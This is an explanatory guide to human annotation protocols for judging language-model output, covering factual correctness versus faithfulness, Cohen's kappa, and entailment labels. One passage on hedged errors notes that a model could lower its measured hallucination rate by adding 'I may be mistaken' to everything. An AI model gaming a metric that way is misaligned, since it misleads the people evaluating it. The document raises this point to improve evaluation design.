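# Designing human annotation protocols for factuality and relevance

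## What annotators are asked to judge, and what makes a judgement reliable

Human annotators of language-model output read text that a model has written and label it, for example as "supported", "false" or "irrelevant". Researchers and companies use the labels to compare models, to train them, and to check the software that grades them automatically. The annotation protocol specifies what annotators judge, what they may look up, which labels they can choose from, and how to combine several people's votes into one label. Two protocols can produce opposite labels for the same text even when no annotator makes a mistake.

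Suppose someone asks a model when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model gives this answer (invented here as an example):

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for that year's World's Fair in Paris. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1931, when the Empire State Building opened.

The answer's last sentence is wrong, because the Chrysler Building had passed the tower in height by 1930. Whether an annotator catches the error depends on what they check the answer against. An annotator who has only the reference answer, "1889", can confirm the opening date and nothing else. One with a search engine will find out about the Chrysler Building and mark an error. One told to check the answer against a travel leaflet that repeats the 1931 date will mark the last sentence as correct.

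The judgement also depends on how much text each label covers. Annotators who give the whole answer one label would mark it inaccurate, while those who label each sentence would mark two right and one wrong. The protocol's designers also have to decide what counts as an error. If the task is to judge whether the model answered the question, 1889 is correct and the mistake about New York is incidental. If any false detail counts as an error, the answer fails.

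### The working parts of a protocol

A protocol settles such questions through nine parts:

- The criterion is the quality under judgement, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
- The labels are the verdicts an annotator can choose from, with a definition for each.
- The evidence is whatever the annotator may consult, from a single reference answer to the open web.
- The unit is the stretch of text that receives one label, from a whole answer down to a single claim (one checkable statement taken from a longer output).
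- The form is the screen or sheet on which annotators tick a box, pick a point on a scale or rank several answers.
- The instructions explain how to apply the labels, above all in doubtful cases.
- The annotators are the people themselves, with whatever number, expertise and training the researcher has settled on.
- The combination rule turns several people's votes into one label.
- The checks are the tests that researchers run on the labels, such as a second pass by new people.

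To build a Japanese benchmark, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*) put questions about misleading information from Japanese social media to a pool of eleven language models and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators judged whether each claim was true at a stated date and how much it mattered to the question. For truth, the main labels were "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The annotators worked from up to ten web pages per claim, which the researchers had already collected from a list of 1,397 approved domains, and recorded the passage that decided their judgement. Votes backed by a passage outranked votes without one, so a claim counted as supported if one annotator found supporting evidence and the other two found nothing either way.

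As a check, two other people relabelled 50 of the claims. Their factuality labels and the original ones all matched on 94% of the sample. This is slightly less reassuring than it looks because the checkers received the passage that the original annotators had chosen. They could catch a misreading of the evidence but would probably have missed a poor choice of evidence.

### Factual correctness, faithfulness and relevance

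Factual correctness is whether a statement is true of the world, as far as the permitted evidence shows. Faithfulness is whether a given source supports the statement, even if the source is wrong. The annotator with the search engine was judging factual correctness, and the one with the leaflet was judging faithfulness. The two verdicts can differ when the source is wrong, as the leaflet is, or when it lacks the relevant information. For example, the sentence about the World's Fair is true, but a reference answer that reads "1889" doesn't support it.

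Some researchers confuse factuality with faithfulness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examined how researchers test hallucination detectors, which are programs meant to flag a model's false statements. Several of the studies it reviewed labelled an answer as false when it did not match a short reference answer closely enough, which is much nearer to a test of faithfulness.

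Relevance is whether a text or claim bears on the question or need it is meant to serve, regardless of whether it is true. The sentence about the tallest structure would be no more relevant to the opening date if it named the right building. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the authors judged whether evidence supported each claim, and then judged separately whether the claim was relevant to the prompt, "treating the claim as true". This wording is worth copying, since without it annotators may well mark a claim as irrelevant because they know it is false.

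### Why annotators can agree and both be wrong

Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same items agree, while validity is how far they measure what they are meant to measure. In his slides *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (2012), Artstein compares two thermometers, a mercury one whose readings stay within 0.1°C and a less reliable infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. If the mercury thermometer's scale were printed two degrees too high, its readings would be just as consistent, but they would all be wrong.

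Researchers usually report reliability because validity is hard to measure. As Steen points out in *Holistic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, the true quality of the output is what the study is trying to find out, so there is nothing to compare the judgements with. Low reliability is still a useful warning, because disagreement means that either some annotators are wrong or the scheme does not fit the material, according to Artstein and Poesio (2008) in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of the subject. High reliability proves less because, as they write, two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

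Annotators could agree on a wrong label for the Eiffel Tower answer in several ways. Two working from memory might both think of the Empire State Building first. Two with the same leaflet would make the same mistake independently. A faulty instruction should worry a protocol designer most, because careful annotators will follow it. If both annotators are told to accept only what the reference answer states, when the aim is to find out what is true, both will reject the sentence about the World's Fair. They will agree perfectly on a label that is wrong for its purpose, and adding more annotators would not help.

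### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two people choosing at random between two equally likely labels will agree on about half the items, and with three labels, about a third. Raw agreement percentages are therefore not comparable between protocols with different numbers of labels.

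Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached, divided by the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Take 100 claims that two annotators have each labelled as supported or unsupported:

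| | B: supported | B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A: unsupported | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two annotators agreed on 90 of the 100 claims, so observed agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if they chose independently but used each label as often as they actually did. Each chose "supported" half the time, so both would choose it by chance on 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 of the claims. The same holds for "unsupported", so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which means the annotators reached 80% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

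Kappa falls quickly as disagreements increase. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people classify 100 utterances and agree on 70 of them, but because chance agreement is 0.54, kappa is only about 0.35. Kappa also depends on how balanced the labels are, so the same 90% agreement can give a very different kappa when one label is rare.

Valjakka and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.81 when two people independently judged the factual correctness of the same 300 model answers. This agreement is strong for this kind of work and suggests that people can apply a well-defined factuality criterion consistently to short answers.

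Agreement figures depend on whether annotators work independently. Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, had two linguistics students rate summaries of posts from a customer-service forum. The students also rated how useful the original posts were to the customer's query, which is close to a relevance judgement. Working separately on 50 items with a five-point scale, they gave the same rating 38% of the time, and kappa was 0.005. After they met to discuss their disagreements, kappa rose to 0.47. The meetings may have cleared up misunderstandings, but one student may also have persuaded the other, and the later figure cannot separate the two effects. Because that figure is the result of negotiation, a researcher who reports it should also give the earlier one.

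### What the labels are for

A bad protocol causes harm when people rely on its labels, most obviously to compare models. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the main annotator found factual errors in 38% of answers from Gemma-2-9B, 45% from Llama-3-8B and 51% from Mistral-7B, all small and now old models. If the annotator had marked every detail missing from the reference answer as an error, a model that added true details would have scored worse. The ranking might then have changed even though the answers were the same.

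Developers also train models on human labels, and researchers train automatic graders on them, so mistakes in the protocol carry over to these systems. If the labels treat true additions as errors, training will push a model to leave out additional information.

Human labels are increasingly used to test automatic judges, which are language models prompted to grade the output of other models. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied papers on long-form text generation from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. The share with human evaluation was falling while the use of automatic judges appeared to be rising, suggesting that researchers now rely on fewer human labels to check more machine labels.

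The human audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows why human annotators are still needed. Where the two annotators reached a consensus, they confirmed 99% of a language model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels. Anyone who used that model to filter out irrelevant claims would have discarded many relevant ones. An audit like this also needs a sound protocol, because if the annotators apply the wrong criterion, the model judge that best matches them will repeat their error in everything it grades.

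Mistakes in the instructions can also be expensive to fix. Niwa and colleagues put the cost of their labels at about $7.50 a claim, or roughly $14,000 for the whole set. A researcher who discovers after labelling that the instructions didn't specify the date as of which facts should be judged may have to pay much of that again.

### What studies have reported about their protocols

For a long time, researchers in natural language generation, the field that studies how computers produce text, were careless about defining what they asked raters to judge. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019, containing 478 separate evaluations of some quality of a text. The papers used 204 different names for these qualities, which the survey team reduced to 71 by grouping the names according to what people had apparently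 rated. Papers also used the same name for different qualities. "Accuracy" covered four, including whether a reader could tell what a phrase referred to. The papers did not define the quality in 279 of the 478 evaluations, and in 311 they did not print the question that the raters had answered. When nine members of the team independently tried to work out what ten further papers had measured, their agreement on the criterion was 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa on which 0 again means chance.

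Van der Lee and colleagues (2021) surveyed 304 papers in *Human evaluation of automatically generated text*. Only 19% reported any agreement between raters, according to figures that Iskender and colleagues cite from the survey. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, looked at ten years of papers and concluded that agreement in most of the data fell short of the usual thresholds for reliability.

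Reporting has since improved, but unevenly. Mei and colleagues found that only around half of the papers they analysed included the guidelines for annotators or justified the choice of qualities to rate. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Most papers now state how they recruited annotators and how many items those annotators labelled. They often leave out how the annotators were trained, whether anyone adjudicated (settled disagreements with a further judgement), and how well the annotators agreed. These omissions are most common in studies that evaluate models.

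## True, or supported by the source: choosing the criterion

A study that says its annotators judged "accuracy" or "hallucination" without defining the term may have asked them either whether the text was true or whether a source supported it. The two questions have the same answer for many outputs. Valjakka and colleagues wrote both criteria as formulas, which show exactly where the answers differ.

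### The two criteria as rules

Call the model's answer *a* and the reference answer *R*, and treat *a* as a list of claims, each of them *c*. The rules are then:

- *a* fails on faithfulness if, for at least one claim, R ⊭ c
- *a* fails on factual correctness if, for at least one claim, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false

Here R ⊭ c means that the reference does not give enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim. A specific claim gives a detail that a person could look up, such as a name, date or number. Annotators use whatever outside evidence the protocol allows to decide whether the claim is false.

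The rules differ on claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. Valjakka and colleagues set out four cases, illustrated here with invented answers to the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" The reference answer is "1889".

| Answer | Type | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1889" | Correct, nothing added | Pass | Pass |
| "1889, and it was the world's tallest structure until 1931" | Correct, with a false addition | Fail | Fail |
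| "1899" | Wrong | Fail | Fail |
| "1889, for the World's Fair in Paris" | Correct, with a true addition | Fail | Pass |

Of the four, only the correct answer with a true addition separates the criteria.

The formulas also give different results in two situations outside the table. A vague claim that the reference doesn't mention, such as "it was popular from the start", fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness even if it is wrong, because it isn't specific. And if the reference itself is wrong, like the travel leaflet, an answer that repeats the mistake is faithful but false. The study's annotators would probably have passed such an answer and failed a correct one that contradicted the reference, because they compared each answer with the reference first and looked elsewhere only if it didn't settle a claim. A protocol for factual correctness therefore still needs someone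 to check the references.

### Changing the criterion for automatic judges

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception). Three models answered each question, which gave 900 question-answer pairs. One person labelled all 900 for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them. Kappa between the two was 0.81 overall and lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690.

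Seven language models then judged the same 900 answers under different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim the reference did not support, and ruled out outside knowledge. Another used the factual-correctness criterion and distinguished "absent from reference" from "contradicted by reference". The table compares four of the judges with the main human annotator on the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B. A false alarm is an answer that the judge rejected and the human accepted, and a miss is the reverse.

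| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.779 | 110 → 20 | 1 → 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 0.756 | 70 → 15 | 3 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 27 → 17 | 16 → 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 | 0.303 | 59 → 13 | 36 → 85 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 failed 110 of the 166 answers that the human had passed. On Mistral-7B's answers, its kappa was 0.021, barely better than chance, and the factual prompt raised it to 0.619. These rejections are errors only if the goal is factual correctness, and GPT-5.4 may have judged faithfulness well.

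Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed. It matched the factual-correctness labels fairly well even under the faithfulness prompt, so it probably did not apply that prompt literally. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two models responded so differently to the same instruction. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, got worse because it began to pass false answers.

The factual prompt was also longer and included a series of decision steps, which might have helped by themselves. To check, the researchers wrote a short and a step-by-step version for each criterion and ran all four on GPT-5-mini. The kappas for all 900 answers were:

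| | Short prompt | Prompt with decision steps |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

The criterion affected agreement far more than the steps did. Under the faithfulness criterion, the steps lowered agreement, perhaps because they led the judge to apply the wrong criterion more thoroughly.

Another experiment tested whether additions caused the false alarms. The researchers took 140 answers that both human annotators had passed and used a language model to delete everything but the core answer, without rewording. Human checkers rejected two of the shortened versions. The other 138 averaged 16 words, down from 48. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, had wrongly failed 52.9% of the full answers but failed only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Additions therefore caused a large share of the false alarms. They may also account for some of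 the remaining ones, because the checkers confirmed only that the core answer had survived, not that every addition had been removed.

### What follows for human protocols

Valjakka and colleagues varied the criterion only for machine judges. Their human annotators judged only factual correctness, and the researchers left human faithfulness labels for future work. The jump from 0.306 to 0.779 therefore does not indicate how much human labels would change with the criterion.

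The direction of the change is easier to predict, because only the faithfulness rule requires annotators to fail true additions. We can't work out from the formulas how literally people would take the instruction. Some might pass an addition because they know it is true, much as Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have done.

A protocol designer can deal with this easily by telling annotators how to treat information that is missing from the reference. For factual correctness, the instruction might be, "Do not mark a detail as an error just because the reference leaves it out. Check whether it is true." For faithfulness, annotators would instead mark a detail as an error if the reference leaves it out, even if it is true. A correct answer with a true addition makes a good practice item because it is the only one of the four cases that shows which rule an annotator is using.

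### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Faithfulness has a longer history in summarization research, where annotators always have a source to check against. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) ran a large human evaluation of summaries by the neural models of the time and found substantial content that was unfaithful to the input document. Theirs is the paper usually cited for the distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts.

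Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give an example that fits each type. The intrinsic error is in a generated text that lists six basketball players with four All-Star MVP awards each, when four of them have only three in the source. The extrinsic one is in a summary of a football story, which adds that Blackpool are bottom of their division. This isn't in the article, but it may well be true. Calling it a hallucination makes sense if the criterion is support from the article, but as Valjakka and colleagues point out, "extrinsic" does not mean "factually incorrect".

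### The "according to the source" test

Rashkin and colleagues turned faithfulness into a test that they named Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A source supports a sentence if a reader would accept the words "According to the source" in front of it. Annotators apply the test in four steps:

1. They read the model's output, along with any earlier conversation but without the source, and say whether they can understand all of it. If they can't, they stop there.
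2. They see the source for the first time. Before comparing, they work out what the output means, using the conversation but not the source.
3. They put "according to the document" in front of that meaning and ask whether the result is accurate.
4. They answer yes only if the source supports all the information in the output.

Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the model replies "he was 25 years old". In context, this means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The source gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968, so it supports the reply, although the annotator has to do the subtraction. However, a reply fails if it adds even a small detail that the source doesn't support. If the source says that the New York subway opened in 1904, the reply "late 1904" fails.

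The first step is necessary because an annotator can't check a sentence against a source without knowing what the sentence claims. For example, one summary in the instructions begins "the project is hoped to open at the former arts centre". Someone who has the article open will know which project this is and may not notice that the summary doesn't say which project it means. Rashkin and colleagues found that they had to hide the source during this step to keep annotators strict.

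The first question also affects the scores, because the researchers calculated the share of supported outputs only among those that annotators had understood. On one set of conversational questions, a small model scored 82.6% without training on the task and 87.9% with it. But annotators had understood only 43% of the first version's answers, against 99% of the second's. Multiplying the figures shows that about 36% of the first version's answers were both clear and supported, compared with 87% of the second's, a much larger difference than in the support scores alone.

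Annotators agreed fairly well on whether the source supported the output, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets. Agreement on whether they could understand the output varied more, from 0.46 for news summaries to 0.91 for one set of conversations. Two of the authors also judged 50 of the summaries. Alpha between their consensus and the annotators' judgments was 0.61 for support but −0.04 for understanding, which is no better than chance. The authors were stricter than the annotators about vague wording. For summaries, the first question needs clearer rules than "can you understand this?", because the answer depends partly on what the reader already knows.

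Background knowledge causes trouble at the later steps too. Three of five annotators failed an answer about Ann Veneman, a former US agriculture secretary, because the source referred to her only as "she" and "Veneman". The other two evidently thought the surname was enough. Rashkin and colleagues found that their instructions needed rules for such cases, such as whether a source must give a person's first and last names.

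This study also provides some of the human evidence missing from the experiment with automatic judges. The annotators applied the test to reference answers written by people, including one that said "You'll Never Walk Alone" came from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The source named the musical but not the year, so they failed the answer even though the date is correct. They also failed 46% of the news summaries written as references, counting only those they had understood, and 84% of the replies in a set of conversations whose writers had been free to add their own thoughts. Although some of these additions were untrue or were opinions, the results suggest that people will apply a faithfulness rule literally when the instructions are firm. A direct comparison would need annotators to judge the same answers under each criterion.

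Later researchers have adapted the test. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) used it for answers that come with a cited passage, and counted an answer as attributable only if a majority of raters said yes to both questions. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) had three raters per answer and required two votes for "attributed". Under either rule, an answer that raters can't understand gets the same final label as one that the source doesn't support, so anyone who wants to know why a system fails should keep the two responses separate. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), annotators checked whether each sentence of the source supported the answer. Unlike a single verdict on a long document, these labels show readers where the support is.

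### When a wrong answer comes with a hedge

Neither formula determines how to label an answer that is wrong but admits uncertainty. Under the protocol of Valjakka and colleagues, "I think the tower opened in 1899, but I'm not certain" fails because the date contradicts the reference. "I am not sure" passes because it makes no claim that could be false.

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers, and one of its two datasets follows a different rule. Its annotators labelled a fabricated or unsupported claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact. If the model expressed uncertainty or said that it didn't know, they treated a wrong answer as an error but not a hallucination. Two annotators applied this rule to answers from 17 models, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.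 People can evidently make this distinction consistently, at least on these questions.

Whether to separate confident errors from hedged ones depends on what the labels are for. The distinction is useful in a study of misleading answers, because a falsehood is more likely to mislead someone when the model states it confidently than when it presents it as a guess. A study of models' factual accuracy doesn't need it, since a hedged error is just as wrong. If hedged answers are exempt, a model could also lower its hallucination rate by adding "I may be mistaken" to everything, without getting any more answers right. Annotators can avoid this problem by using two labels, one for whether the answer is correct and the other for whether the model presented it as fact.

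The competition's other dataset had a broader guideline. Annotators labelled an answer as hallucinated if it contained any claim that was "factually incorrect, fabricated, unsupported, misleading, or contextually inconsistent", and the published description makes no exception for hedging. The list mixes the two criteria, since an added claim may be true but unsupported. Agreement was again high (kappa 0.92), so the annotators seem to have settled on a common reading, but an outsider can't tell from the guideline alone what it was.

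The organisers combined both datasets to train and develop detectors, then tested them only on the one whose guidelines exempt hedged errors. In the task on new questions, the winning system scored 94.1 in development and 77.2 in the test, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Alansari and colleagues attribute such drops to the harder questions in the test set. That is plausible, but the change in guidelines may also have contributed, because a detector trained to flag every wrong answer would lose marks for flagging hedged ones.

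### Which criterion suits which task

Faithfulness is normally the right criterion for summaries. People read a summary to find out what a document says, and a detail from elsewhere misinforms them about the document even if it is true. Faithfulness is also normally right for answers with citations, because readers should be able to confirm a claim in the source cited for it.

A faithful answer may still be false, though. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left that to a separate task. Annotators also had to ignore relevance, so a well-supported reply to the wrong question passed. The test doesn't apply to commands or to most questions, and in casual conversation, requiring strict support may make replies less engaging.

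For open questions with a short reference answer, factual correctness is usually the better criterion, because a reference such as "1889" is meant to identify the right answer, not to list everything a good answer could contain. Judging correctness takes more work, since annotators have to research details that the reference doesn't cover, and the protocol has to specify which outside sources count and as of what date. Judging faithfulness requires only the source, and the verdict stays the same when the facts change.

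Some products need both criteria. A search assistant may make a true statement but cite a page that doesn't support it. Annotators can record this if they give separate labels for "Does the cited page support this?" and "Is this true?" Two labels cost more to collect than one, but a developer who sees "unsupported, true" knows to fix the citation and leave the sentence alone.

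## Entailment, neutral and contradiction: what the three labels mean

Natural language inference is the study of what one text allows a reader to conclude about another. When an annotator checks a claim against a source, researchers in this field call the source the premise and the claim the hypothesis. They usually give annotators three labels. Entailment means that the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction means that it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral means that it does neither. For example, the premise "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" entails that the tower opened in the nineteenth century, contradicts the claim that it opened in 1899, and is neutral on whether it was built for a World's Fair.

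The faithfulness and factual-correctness rules differ only on neutral claims. Both rules therefore rely on annotators agreeing on the boundaries between the three labels, but annotators often disagree about them.

### From two labels to three

The scheme began with two labels, true and false. In 2005, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini organised Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE), a competition in which programs had to decide whether a short news text supported a statement, called the hypothesis. They described the task in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) of PASCAL, the European research network behind the competition. Annotators marked a pair true if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, and false otherwise. They were to accept inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)". For example, one text reported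 a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. He could have been wounded that day and died in 1994, but the label was true because hardly anyone would read the text that way.

Two annotators agreed on about 80% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.6. The organisers discarded the other 20%, and one of them then removed a further 13% that looked controversial. Three competing teams later checked some or all of the remaining labels and agreed with 91% to 96% of them. Those rates are weak evidence of how well people agree on ordinary text, because the organisers had already removed the third of the pairs that were disputed or looked controversial.

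With only two labels, "false" covered both statements that the text ruled out and statements it didn't mention. At the third challenge, in 2007, the organisers of an optional pilot separated the two with the labels "yes", "no" and "unknown". According to the Stanford NLP Group's page for the pilot, they wanted to push systems towards "more precise informational distinctions". In *Contradictions and Justifications*, Voorhees (2008) explains that "no" applies when a person would most likely conclude that the text and hypothesis could not both be true.

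Two assessors independently labelled each of the pilot's 800 pairs and agreed on 83%. In 125 of their 136 disagreements, one assessor chose "unknown". In the other 11, one chose "yes" and the other "no". Assessors were least consistent in labelling contradiction. At least one chose "no" for 120 pairs, but both chose it for only 66. Some disagreements were about background knowledge, such as whether Hollywood counts as Los Angeles. The organisers of the next RTE challenge still adopted the three-way scheme.

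Later datasets kept the three labels but changed what annotators were told. For SICK (2014), a set of almost 10,000 sentence pairs derived from picture captions, annotators received one example of each label and no strict definitions. In 2015, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced SNLI, a set of more than 550,000 pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed people a photo's caption and asked for three descriptions of the photo: one definitely true, one definitely false and one that might be true.

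Captions are short and simple, and the label seldom depends on their tense or on the beliefs they report. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus*, Williams and colleagues therefore introduced MultiNLI, which draws on many genres of text. Its annotators wrote sentences that were true, false or neutral in the context of a given premise.

The threshold for entailment differs between datasets. RTE counted a very probable inference as entailment, while SNLI required its writers to produce something definitely true.

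### Strict logic or ordinary inference

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. Korman, Mack and colleagues show in *Defining Textual Entailment* why this is a poor definition to give annotators. It excludes obvious inferences, such as from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country. It also allows absurd ones. A self-contradictory text can never be true, so by this definition it entails everything, including statements on unrelated subjects.

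The RTE organisers instead asked what a reader would infer. Korman and colleagues prefer what a reader "would be justified in inferring", which matters when readers tend to draw the same wrong conclusion. Suppose a source says that the Eiffel Tower lost its height record to a New York skyscraper. Many people would infer that this was the Empire State Building, but the source doesn't justify that inference.

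Korman and colleagues also require the inference to come from what the text asserts. Someone who reads "All your base are belong to us" will probably conclude that the writer isn't a native English speaker, but they infer this from the grammar rather than from anything the sentence asserts.

Researchers disagreed from the start about how much annotators should read into a text. In 2005, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch argued for a more precise definition of the task, with limits on the use of world knowledge and separate categories for different kinds of inference. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and that researchers should model the inferences people actually make. An abstract for a talk that year in Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* gives an example of the kind of inference he wanted to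 include. Readers of a report that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US should be able to conclude that the US has such subsidies. The report presupposes this without asserting it, so a stricter scheme might put the inference in a separate category.

If annotators are left to choose between the two approaches, they will choose differently. In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Buis and colleagues (2019) had twelve graduate students relabel 224 pairs from SICK and explain each decision. Three of them judged whether "A man is talking on the phone" entails "A man is making a phone call". One chose entailment, another chose neutral because the man might not have started the call, and the third chose contradiction because they thought that making a call ruled out talking on the phone.

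The direction of the inference mattered too. All twelve agreed that a dog sprinting in the water is running in the water, but with the sentences swapped, three chose entailment and nine chose neutral. The three treated "sprinting" and "running" as interchangeable in everyday use, whereas the others followed the dictionary. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli et al., 2023), a larger study of SICK, attributed opposing labels more to this clash between common sense and logic than to uncertainty.

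Neither approach suits every task, so annotators need to know which one to use. The 2019 study recommends telling them whether to be strict or lenient and showing them how to treat pairs like running and sprinting. Strictness is usually safer for checking citations, although annotators can still use arithmetic and basic geography if the instructions allow it.

### Whether both texts describe the same event

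The label for the pair "A woman is carrying a bag" and "A woman is not carrying a bag" depends on whether both sentences are about the same woman at the same moment. If they are, they cannot both be true, and the label is contradiction. If they are about two different women, both could be true, and the label is neutral. The sentences don't show which reading is correct, so the protocol has to specify one.

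SICK's instructions did not tell annotators that the sentences came from picture captions, as Kalouli and colleagues point out in the 2019 study. The annotators therefore had no particular reason to put both women in one scene, and the pair was labelled neutral. The twelve students who relabelled SICK were told to imagine the first sentence as a photo caption and to treat matching people and events as the same. Their labels differed from the originals in 17% of cases. Not all of these differences were due to the caption instruction, because the new guidelines also included fuller definitions and rules for awkward cases.

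SNLI had already dealt with the problem by treating both sentences as descriptions of one photo. The woman with the bag and the woman without it are then the same person, so the sentences contradict each other.

This still doesn't settle how to label a hypothesis unrelated to the premise. In the 2019 study, one premise was about two sumo wrestlers fighting and the hypothesis was about a man riding a water toy. Some annotators chose contradiction because the people and activities were completely different. The researchers considered this a mistake, since the premise gives no information about a man on a water toy.

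However, if the hypothesis is supposed to describe the photo of two wrestlers, it is wrong, and contradiction is a reasonable label. SNLI's annotators seem to have read hypotheses this way. All five who judged the pair agreed that "A man is driving down a lonely road" contradicts a caption about a race car starting up in front of a crowd. An instruction to imagine a photo allows both readings, so designers need a separate rule for unrelated pairs.

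Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, call the same-event assumption "reference determinacy". The assumption is sensible when someone wrote the hypothesis while looking at the premise, but a premise retrieved by a search engine may be about something else. For example, an annotator might check the Eiffel Tower's opening date against the retrieved sentence "The tower opened to the public in 1894". An annotator who assumes that both texts are about the same tower will report a contradiction, but the sentence could have come from a page about Blackpool Tower, which opened in 1894.

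To find out how often models make this mistake, Chen and colleagues took claims from two fact-checking datasets and retrieved Wikipedia passages for each with a search program. A model trained on inference datasets then compared the claims with sentences from the passages. The researchers sampled 1,143 cases in which the sentence came from the wrong Wikipedia page but the model still predicted entailment or contradiction, and labelled them by hand. They judged 905 to be neutral, 135 ambiguous, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments, so only 9% were entailments or contradictions. This figure does not measure the model's general accuracy, because the sample consisted of the cases most likely to be wrong.

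They then tested other models on the same cases. T5-large, an older language model they had trained on five inference datasets, found 92% of the true contradictions, but only 16% of the contradictions it reported were real. When they trained it on SNLI alone, only 8% were real. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google has since replaced, 37% were real after it saw eight examples.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the same-event assumption in the training data was responsible by removing entailments and contradictions whose two sentences shared few words, since many of these were probably labelled that way because of the assumption. T5-large's figure rose from 16% to 20%. The assumption may account for part of the problem, but word overlap is a crude way to detect it, and the researchers also rebalanced the labels when they removed the pairs.

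People can tell these cases apart when they have labels for them. Three of the authors independently labelled 102 of the pairs as entailment, contradiction, neutral or ambiguous, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.83. They had devised the labels, so new annotators might agree less. Even so, anyone checking a claim against a retrieved page should first establish whether both are about the same person, object or event.

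### What neutral covers

Annotators choose neutral when neither other label fits, which can happen for different reasons. The examples below come from Chen and colleagues and the two studies of student annotators, and some sentences are shortened.

| Why neither label fits | Premise | Hypothesis | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | Explorers have found deposits of rare-earth elements | Wales has a large region rich in coal | A different source |
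| Plausible but unstated | A woman is running a marathon in a park | The woman is running fast | More information about this run |
| Ambiguous | He made his directorial debut in 2009 | Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001 | Finding out who "he" is |
| Undecidable as worded | A white dog is standing on a grassy hill | A dog is standing on the side of a mountain | A rule on whether a hill counts as a mountain |

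Of the twelve students, three labeled the dog pair entailment, four contradiction and five neutral. They disagreed about the meaning of "mountain", so more facts about the dog would not have helped them.

Chen and colleagues counted a pair as ambiguous if any reading of an unclear reference would let the evidence support or refute the claim. If "he" is Sabbir Khan, the sentence about 2009 refutes the claim about 2001, so the pair is ambiguous. The coal example is neutral because coal isn't a rare-earth element, so no reading would let the evidence support or refute the claim.

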